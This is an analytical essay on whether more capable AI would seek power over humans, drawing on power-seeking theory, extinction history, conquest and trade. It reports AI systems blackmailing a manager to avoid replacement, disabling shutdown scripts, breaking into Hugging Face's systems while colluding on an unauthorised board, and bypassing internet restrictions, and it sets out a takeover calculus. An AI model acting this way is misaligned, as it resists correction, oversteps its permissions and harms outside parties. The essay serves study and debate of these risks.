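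The April paper also warned of a "Wuhan moment". Boudry took this to mean that AI might soon break out as the COVID-19 virus did, and objected that the virus's lineage had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years. The three reply that they meant that people knew how such diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks beforehand. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble.

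### Agreement about uncontrolled copying

Despite this disagreement, everyone in the debate thinks it would be dangerous to let AIs copy themselves and compete without human control. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks's conclusion would be right under those conditions. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks some will probably get loose one day, by accident or through malice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute.

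One reader of Boudry's first essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are much friendlier than wolves, because people bred their ancestors. Feral AIs might also start out docile. How long they stayed that way would depend on how fast they multiplied and whether docility helped them do it.

Enforcing a ban requires a way to tell when a system can evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether the system can start new copies of itself; whether its instructions, memories or tools persist from one copy to the next; whether it can change them; whether anything, such as profit or escaping detection, determines which versions last; and whether it can reach the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers. They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry and forbid agents from renting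 computing power by themselves. These rules could limit feral AIs even if no one settles whether AIs have real goals. They would do less to stop a company from deliberately selecting a dishonest but profitable system.

### Did rivalry override caution in 2026?

Hendrycks's argument also assumes that developers under competitive pressure will sacrifice safety. Their behaviour in 2026 gives mixed evidence. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is very close to what Hendrycks predicted, because the policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead over rivals.

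OpenAI's conduct later that year fits his prediction less well. In July, while being tested on their hacking skills, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

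These decisions slowed a company in a close race, so rivalry doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI acted after its agents had misbehaved or a model had done badly in tests, while Anthropic's old pledge was meant to apply before anything went wrong. Competition may weaken precautions more when nobody has yet seen the danger. OpenAI's caution may also have been partly commercial, as Cowen and Boudry would expect, because few customers want an agent that attacks strangers' computers.

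A two-week pause takes up about 4 percent of a year, which probably does little harm to a leading developer. Longer pauses would be a harder test of Hendrycks's premise, because developers that pause could lose customers and investors to those that don't. A few months is too short a time to tell whether this will happen.

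## Would a more capable agent seek power over a less capable one?

Hendrycks expects competition to make AI systems selfish, but Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on competition. If power helps with almost any goal, a capable agent has a reason to gain it, and weaker parties may struggle to keep their own.

### Reasons instead of urges

Omohundro called shared means such as survival and resources "drives". In 2008 he defined these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a definition Bostrom quotes. Bostrom thought "drive" was misleading because an agent can see that something would help it without feeling an urge to do it, as people do when they file tax returns. He expected agents to pursue these means more reliably as intelligence rises, because more intelligent agents are better at seeing what would help them.

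He also allowed for exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy if another with the same goal carries on. An agent might even choose to change its goal so that it values keeping promises for its own sake, if others could check this and would then make deals with it. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational AI might let people correct its goals, but it would still have a reason to gather resources for whatever goal it had at the time.

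In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
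2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

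In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5 percent, a figure he called highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. Someone can think each premise is more likely true than not and still think a catastrophe is unlikely, because six premises with a 60 percent chance each have a combined chance of just under 5 percent.

He doesn't rely much on the comparison with gorillas or chimpanzees. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. He worries about what happens if that shaping fails. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to stop the cleanup, whereas an agent that wanted power would actively work against the people trying to correct it.

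### A proof by counting

The third and fourth premises depend on power being useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove something close to this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork and can't turn back once it chooses a path. If it goes left, it shuts down. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose one of three end states: a workshop, a garden or a library. We don't know what the robot wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states, including shutdown, independently from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so a robot that plans perfectly goes right three times in four, even if it doesn't fear shutdown or enjoy being in charge. With n end states on the right, the chance is n/(n + 1), which is 99.9 percent for a thousand end states.

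Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is its reward there, and V\*(s) is the most reward it could collect from s onwards. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the agent's current reward, and the fraction in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, because the robot can only stay there and collect that state's reward. The junction has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the highest of three such rewards.

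The theorem applies to any set of rewards and doesn't depend on random draws. For example, the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, in worlds with the right kind of symmetry, at least half of the possible assignments favour the move that keeps more options open. Their proof is that whenever an assignment favours left, swapping the reward on the left with one from the right produces an assignment that favours right, so left can never have a majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small world much like this one, where several such swaps are available.

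The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

These results rest on several assumptions. The agent always follows a perfect plan, which real trained systems rarely do. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can tell which one it is in, and its rewards depend only on those states. In the Pac-Man case, the agent also cares only about its long-run average reward, so what happens along the way doesn't matter. "Most" means most assignments of rewards, with each one counted equally, however likely a developer would be to produce it.

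Turner and colleagues acknowledge this last assumption. They note that developers usually try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find one of the exceptions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### Goals aren't random draws

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that we can learn very little about which goals a trained agent will have by counting the possible ones. Suppose he meets an old woman who needs help crossing the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled his values among these outcomes, three-quarters of the shuffles would have him commit a crime. But it isn't luck that he obeys the law, because his upbringing made those other values unlikely, and he would be no more dangerous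 if we thought of ten more crimes he could commit.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the world. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the fork example, suppose the left-hand path led to nine dream rooms instead of one shutdown state. Nine of the twelve end states would be on the left, so the same reasoning would predict that the robot goes left three times in four. If that prediction is correct, developers could make AI safe by building Dreamlands. If it's wrong because a sensible robot would see that the nine rooms are much the same, then the robot's choice depends on what it cares about, and we can't predict it by counting states.

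A defender of the theorem could reply that most useful goals concern the outside world, and a dream room doesn't help with those. That is reasonable, but it relies on knowing something about the goals people give to AI. The theorem was interesting because it seemed to require so little of that knowledge.

If goals come from training, the risk depends on how badly training can go wrong. In one of the failures Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that these were very simple systems, and that none of the failures comes close to a goal that would justify disempowering humanity. An AI can have the wrong goals without being dangerous, for example if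 it cares slightly too much about green tea.

Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the instruction, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would act during a long task, since a system can describe the right action and then do something else. Thorstad's objection removes one reason for expecting dangerous goals, but it doesn't establish that training reliably produces safe ones.

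### When power is worth seeking

Even agents with random goals might not seek power in a worrying sense. Gallow (2024) used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to show that such agents would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, or keep more options open later. But he doesn't think they would generally lean towards power. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow argues that disempowering people could even close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

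These leanings can conflict, and in an online discussion Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. He thought his way of spreading probability over possible desires was most open to objection. It also matters whether we compare whole plans or first steps. In the fork example, going to the library is no more likely to be the best plan than shutting down. Going right is more likely to be the right first step only because three different plans start that way. Gaining power could likewise be a common first step even if no complete plan that includes it is especially likely to be best.

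Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that there is what he calls a grain of truth in the idea that they will. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position is better for any goal, as when extra money would always help, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, as a dead one would, but it can also act.

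Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and then it may be impossible to say which option brings more power. Suppose a canteen picks one of four dishes by lottery. A red ticket lets you strike out one dish, leaving each of the others with a one-third chance. A blue ticket lets you raise one dish to a one-half chance, leaving each of the others with one-sixth. A diner who likes everything except liver should take the red ticket, because it guarantees her a good lunch and the blue one gives her only a five-in-six chance. A diner who likes only lasagne should take the blue ticket, because it gives him a one-half chance of lasagne instead of one-third. Tarsney uses a general version of this choice to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

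The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any preference. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be much more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI that could take over the world than that of one surrounded by strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives.

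The chance of success matters because an agent that fails may lose what it already has. Let 1 be the value of getting everything it wants and 0 the value of ending up with nothing. If it leaves things as they are, it gets v. If it tries to take over, it succeeds with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. A purely calculating agent would try only if

q > v

An agent that already gets 90 percent of what it wants would need better than a 90 percent chance of success for seeking power to be worthwhile. One that gets 5 percent would try if its chance were 6 percent. So an agent that is doing well has little reason to seek power that is hard to win, but one whose goals people are frustrating may still be tempted.

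This gives some support to the vulnerability claim. As the capability gap grows, q rises, and an agent that was once better off leaving its neighbours alone may no longer be. (Deterrence, covered in a later section, works partly by keeping q low.) But the calculation leaves out any dislike the agent might have of taking power. Tarsney allows that such a dislike could outweigh the benefits, though he sees no reason to expect it if we know nothing about the agent's values. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

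### Dominance as an evolved urge

Another objection is that people are projecting their own nature onto machines. In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Our ancestors evolved to care about rank because they lived in groups where high rank brought food and mates, and a machine without that history would have no reason to care about it.

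Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, restates this view for language models. A living thing dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself, and natural selection has given it urges to do so. Competition for scarce food and mates added an urge to get ahead of rivals. A language model has no body to maintain, and its developers select it for being useful. Heylighen thinks that this makes models submissive and that the greater danger is flattery, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

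Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* observes that sheep and pigs still struggle when someone tries to kill them, even after thousands of years of breeding for docility. Breeders started with wild animals that already had a strong instinct to survive. AI developers, by contrast, don't have to remove such an instinct, though they could still put one in by accident.

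This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, whose sand-counter needs no such desire to seek power. Turner and colleagues make the same reply, because their robot goes right without any instinct.

Heylighen's second argument against Bostrom's case is that an agent devoted to one goal would have to consider an impossible number of plans. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, floods, meteorites and every human being, and how its solutions interfered with one another. Heylighen argues that useful intelligence has to ignore nearly all of these possibilities. Language models do this by following what seemed relevant and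 acceptable to the people who wrote their training text, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

He is right that no agent could remove every possible obstacle, but an agent could gain a great deal of power without a complete plan, just as chess programs beat every grandmaster without examining every sequence of moves. Being unable to foresee problems also makes general resources more attractive. Homeowners can't list everything that might go wrong with a house, so they keep savings, which can pay for a new boiler or a new roof.

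Heylighen also grants that an AI might take unethical steps on behalf of a well-meaning user. His example is an assistant that tries to save its user's job by looking for incriminating evidence about the boss and using it for blackmail. He expects developers to prevent obvious wrongs like this through training.

### What AI systems have done

In a similar test in 2025, described in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models from several companies control of the email at a fictional firm. A model could learn from the messages that a manager was about to replace it and was hiding an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan, although nobody had asked them to protect themselves. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few harmless options, and it said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

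Other researchers, including Palisade Research, have tested whether models will allow a shutdown. In some tests, a model working through simple problems was warned that its computer was about to shut down, and it disabled the shutdown program so that it could continue. A few models did this even when told to allow the shutdown. The wording of the instructions made a large difference, though. In some follow-up tests, the resistance disappeared once models were told clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Some of what looked like self-preservation may therefore have been confusion about which instruction mattered more.

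The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a real company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

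This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The agents had a modest goal, and they gained access and information that could help them reach it. METR's finding doesn't suggest that they wanted lasting control over anyone, but they still broke into Hugging Face's systems. The case is also evidence against the hope that models will choose acceptable means by default because they have absorbed human values. But the test was meant to measure hacking skills, so it is weaker evidence of what agents do when booking flights or writing reports.

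### Urges or stories?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret behaviour like this. Language models learn by predicting text, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down and decades of writing about why an AI might seek power. Heylighen says that nothing in a model's training would suggest turning people into paperclips, except perhaps the commentary on Bostrom's thought experiment. Anthropic's email test reads like the opening of a thriller, with a secret, a threat and a deadline. A model might write a blackmail note because that is the most natural way to continue the story, without having any lasting wish to survive.

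Knowing this would not help the manager who received the note, but the explanation affects what developers should do. If models are continuing stories, the behaviour should become rarer when a situation looks less like fiction, and developers could change the stories models learn from or train them to play a more trustworthy character. If models are working out what would help them finish a task, the behaviour should appear whenever something blocks the task, even in dull settings, and should become more effective as models get better at planning.

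The shutdown tests and the Hugging Face intrusion fit the second explanation somewhat better. Machines in thrillers rarely want to finish maths problems or find out how a scoring program works. Developers also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which could teach them to treat a shutdown or a locked server as an obstacle. But people have also written plenty about cheating in exams, and a model could learn from text both how to plan and how villains behave, so both explanations can be true of the same system.

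This evidence suggests that some AI systems will take forbidden steps to complete a task or avoid replacement, at least in tests. That behavior doesn't require an urge to dominate, and it is much less than seeking permanent power over humanity. The evidence is still enough to rule out the view that only evolved creatures would behave this way.

### From seeking power to harming the weaker

An agent could seek power without harming anyone weaker. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly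 argue that a nation-state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

An agent can gain power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any other suggests. Each then has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. The friends come into conflict only if they want different toppings and refuse to give way. One of them can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power tend to disempower others.

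The argument for power-seeking supports a prediction of harm only if we also assume that the stronger agent wants something the weaker party has or could block, cares too little about the weaker party to hold back, and expects to gain more than it risks. The second assumption holds for Bostrom's sand-counter, which cares only about sand, but it might not hold for an AI that had absorbed even part of ordinary human morality.

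The stronger agent's reasons for seeking power may also change as the gap widens. While people can still shut an AI down, they threaten its plans, so it has a reason to disarm them, but it might fail and lose everything. Once they can no longer interfere, it has less reason to fear them and risks less by pushing them aside. Their safety then depends largely on whether it wants the land, energy or materials they use. It could take these without any hostility, much as a builder can drain a marsh for housing without disliking the frogs that live there.

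## What has happened to species and peoples beside more capable ones?

Gorillas are in much the same position as the frogs in the marsh. Few people wish them harm, but farmers clear their forests and hunters kill them for meat. The NZ Herald quotes Russell, who named the "gorilla problem", as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

The case of gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one that isn't trying to harm it. It doesn't show how often this happens or how badly it usually ends. Mountain gorillas have increased since the 1980s to a little over 1,000, because governments protect them and tourists pay to see them. Rats are much less intelligent than gorillas, and people have tried to exterminate them for centuries, yet they thrive in cities all over the world. An animal's safety therefore depends on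 more than how far its intelligence falls short of ours.

### Large animals and human hunters

Large animals have fared worst beside humans. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. The survivors include elephants, rhinoceroses and the hippopotamus. Very few mammals weighing less than 10 kilograms died out.

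Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about what caused these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were mainly responsible and find little evidence that climate mattered much. Nothing similar had happened for at least 30 million years, although the climate had changed many times. The losses also came at different times on different continents. They were worst in Australasia and mildest in Africa and southern Asia, perhaps because the animals there had evolved alongside human hunters. Most researchers now accept that people contributed but still disagree about how much.

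The hunters need not have intended any of this. Suppose births in a population of 10,000 mammoths exceed natural deaths by 4 percent a year, and hunters kill 5 percent. The population then shrinks by 1 percent a year. After 30 years about 7,400 mammoths remain, and a hunter might barely notice the difference. After 500 years about 66 remain. If the hunters ate nothing but mammoth, they would go hungry as the herds shrank, and the mammoths might recover. But people could live on deer or fish and still kill any mammoth they met. This flexibility made people more capable and also more dangerous to each species they hunted.

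Most of the large animal species that survived also declined, although the loss of competitors might have let them multiply. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* estimates the past populations of 139 living species from their genomes and finds that numbers fell in 91 percent of them. The declines became universal between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than it fits changes in climate. The study estimates that the total mass of large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over the past 50,000 years. Such percentages need caution because, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out, estimates of how many mammals lived before people spread are very uncertain.

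### More livestock, fewer wild animals

Svenning and colleagues found that about 47 percent of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are now threatened. *Circling the drain* reports that just under 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, in about 520 years. Biologists often assume that without people, about 2 in every 10,000 vertebrate species would die out each century. At that rate, about 73 of the roughly 70,000 known species would have died out in 520 years. The recorded number is nearly ten times as high, and many losses have gone unrecorded.

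Species can also decline severely without dying out. The mass of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, although only about 2 percent of their species have gone extinct, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025). In the 1850s, all wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. People and domesticated mammals make up about 95 percent of all mammal mass, slightly less than the 96 percent that Boudry and Friederich give.

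The total weight of wild land mammals has fallen, even though farming lets the land support a far greater weight of mammals overall. About 100,000 years ago, land mammals weighed some 120 million tonnes, and nearly all of them were wild, according to Our World in Data. People and their livestock now weigh about nine times that. People who expect AI to create enough wealth for everyone therefore need to explain why the weaker party would receive any of it.

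Chickens, like cattle, are numerous but don't live well. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species, but farmers kill most of those they raise for meat within a couple of months, often after a life in a crowded shed. Wolves are much rarer, but they find their own food and choose their own mates. They also starve and die of disease, so living without human management doesn't guarantee that they live well.

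Some wild animals have recovered. Since the 1960s, Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800 percent and its bison and beavers by more than 16,000 percent, all from very low numbers. Svenning and colleagues attribute this to greater public tolerance. People could withdraw that tolerance, and some in the rich regions where most such recoveries have happened already want to cull the animals.

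### How competitors can share a place

In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes with the same food. Each thrived alone, but when he grew them together, one died out. Another pair survived together because one species fed near the bottom of the tube and the other higher up. Results like these support the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that when two species depend on exactly the same limited resources, the better competitor will eventually replace the other, even if its advantage is slight.

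Modern coexistence theory, which the ecologist Peter Chesson did much to develop, states how different two species have to be. They can persist together if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

where ρ is the overlap between their niches, meaning how far they depend on the same things in the same places and at the same times. It is 0 if they don't compete at all and 1 if their needs are identical. The ratio κ₁/κ₂ compares their competitive abilities. If the overlap is 0.9, the better competitor can be only about 1.1 times as good as the other before it drives the other out. If the overlap is 0.1, it can be almost ten times as good.

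The weaker species may survive in much smaller numbers. Imagine two species of finch on an island, each of which would number 1,000 if it lived there alone. If their overlap is 0.5, the standard equations for competition give these results:

| How many times better the stronger competitor is | Stronger finches | Weaker finches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 667 | 667 |
| 1.6 | 917 | 267 |
| 1.9 | 982 | 67 |
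| 2 or more | 1,000 | 0 |

In this model, the stronger finch species eats seeds that the weaker one needs, but no finch attacks another. The stronger species' advantage might come from a better beak rather than from intelligence.

In this theory, a large gap in ability does no harm if the two parties need different things. But if they need even some of the same things and the gap keeps growing, it will eventually exceed 1/ρ, and the weaker party will die out unless something restrains the stronger one. The equations leave out deliberate choices, so we can't use them to predict whether a stronger party would restrain itself.

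### Moravec's marsupials

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to outcompete humans. In a passage quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which he described as a continent of marsupials until a land bridge joined it to North America. Northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, then supposedly wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. He added that governments could tax the robot industries to support people comfortably, perhaps for a long time.

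The real exchange of animals was much slower. It began about 10 million years ago, before the land bridge was complete, and northern groups became dominant in the south only within the past 2.6 million years. Many of the southern mammals, including sloths, armadillos and the native hoofed animals, were placentals rather than marsupials.

Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, used about 20,000 fossil records to investigate why northern mammals did better. They estimated how often genera (groups of closely related species) crossed between the continents, arose and died out. Northern mammals were no more likely to cross than southern ones, and the newcomers didn't produce new genera significantly faster in the south than in the north.

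Higher extinction in South America left fewer native groups to move north. Between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, native genera died out at a rate of 0.32 per million years in South America and 0.18 in North America. At those rates, a southern genus had about a 42 percent chance of surviving the whole period, and a northern one about 62 percent. Most of the fossils come from outside the tropics, so tropical animals may have had a different history.

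Competition from better-adapted newcomers is only one possible cause of the disappearance of southern mammals. South America's own flesh-eating mammals, relatives of the marsupials, seem to have died out before northern carnivores took over their role. A meteorite struck the Pampas about 3.3 million years ago, and the climate turned cooler and drier. Northern carnivores may also have killed hoofed animals that had never faced such predators, and they may have been better hunters because of their teeth or larger brains. In an interview with Azar (2020), Carrillo said it was oversimplified to describe southern mammals as less competitive. Carrillo's *The puzzling history of South American mammals* describes the cause of their disappearance as an open question.

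So the example doesn't support Moravec's general rule. If northern predators did kill off southern animals, it would still be a warning about newcomers, but not evidence that a slightly better nervous system is enough to eliminate a rival. His argument about prices doesn't depend on the fossils. (The next section considers what people could earn by trading with more capable agents.)

### The Neanderthals

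Neanderthals were much closer to us in ability than any living animal. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the main spread of *Homo sapiens* into Europe. Some researchers think our ancestors outcompeted them, perhaps because *Homo sapiens* had larger social networks that helped them share food and ideas.

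Others think the Neanderthals were vulnerable because they were few. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and his colleagues ran simulations in which small Neanderthal populations could die out from inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck, even without competition from *Homo sapiens*. But this explanation alone doesn't easily account for the timing, because the Neanderthals had survived earlier cold periods and disappeared only after our ancestors arrived.

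Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together, and most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa have around 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Suppose modern humans from a much larger population made up 2 percent of the parents in a Neanderthal population each generation. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, less than 2 percent of that population's ancestry would be Neanderthal, even if neither group had any advantage. This example is hypothetical, but a larger population can absorb a smaller one without being more intelligent. Since Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, their disappearance is weak evidence about what happens when one side is much more intelligent.

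### Conquered peoples

Human societies can differ enormously in technology and organisation without differing in natural intelligence. After Europeans reached the Americas in 1492, the indigenous population may have fallen by nine-tenths in little more than a century. Diseases that the Europeans carried but didn't understand caused much of this decline, though war and forced labour also killed many people. Steel and horses helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs, but so did divisions among the weaker peoples, which brought the Spanish thousands of indigenous allies.

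Peaceful intentions didn't always protect a weaker people. In 1835, Māori with muskets landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where the Moriori had a long-standing law against killing. The Moriori met to discuss the danger and decided to keep their law. The invaders killed many of them and enslaved the survivors.

Japan became more capable instead. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, it industrialised and stayed independent. This is a good precedent for people who think catching up is the only safe course. But early in the twentieth century, Japan used its new strength to annex Korea, so its efforts to protect itself made a neighbour less safe.

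The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses the term "state death" for when a country formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) reports that a state died about every three years from 1816 to 1945. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Countries between two rivals were especially vulnerable, which *State Death* (Princeton University Press) describes as central to Fazal's findings.

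Violent state death has been much rarer since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, though the United States didn't claim their territory. Strong states didn't weaken over these decades, and several acquired nuclear weapons. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. A weak state can therefore survive for a long time beside much stronger ones, which counts against the vulnerability claim, at least among human societies.

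Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to establish and enforce. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) says that this norm is now crumbling and that other states may be tempted to follow Russia if it keeps part of Ukraine. In *Holding the World Together?* (2025), Schultz is less worried about a general return to conquest. He estimates that about 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago.

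### What carries over to AI

Habitat loss is a better model than mammoth hunting for the danger AI systems pose, because they don't need people for food, but their computers need electricity, minerals and land, as people do. Machines might avoid some of this overlap by working in deserts or in space. But a very capable agent could find uses for things that weaker agents depend on, as people did when they turned forests into farmland.

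The gorilla comparison fails most clearly because people can choose how to design AI systems, while gorillas, like the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's comparison, did nothing to shape humans. The human lineage arose by chance, as Campanella (2024) observes. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because an attempt to stop it would be evidence that it had misunderstood what people wanted. This gives people an advantage over the gorillas, but only if the design works before the machines become too capable to correct.

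Colonial history is a reason not to rely on AI systems absorbing human values. The conquerors were human, and many belonged to religions that forbade murder and theft. They could recognise suffering and still decide that land or gold mattered more. An AI might not want land or gold for itself, but it could learn to make similar exceptions when a goal seemed important enough.

Conquered peoples also had a chance of recovery that gorillas don't have. According to Fazal, about half of the states taken over by force after 1816 later regained independence, and nationalist resistance made this more likely. Poland did so after more than a century. Its people could learn what their conquerors knew, organise in secret and wait for the empires ruling them to weaken. People who lost control to an AI that could out-think them might find all of this much harder.

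## Would trade keep a less capable party alive?

Moravec expected robots to outbid people for matter, energy and space. Whether they could depends partly on how much people could earn by selling to the robots or their owners. Many economists expect people to earn something even if robots are better at every kind of work. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to show how two countries can both gain from trade even when one is less productive at everything.

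### Being worse at everything

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of trade between two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each still has 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

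In the time each takes to make ten hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15. Economists call these forgone buns the opportunity cost of the hot dogs. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs even though Freedonia makes them faster.

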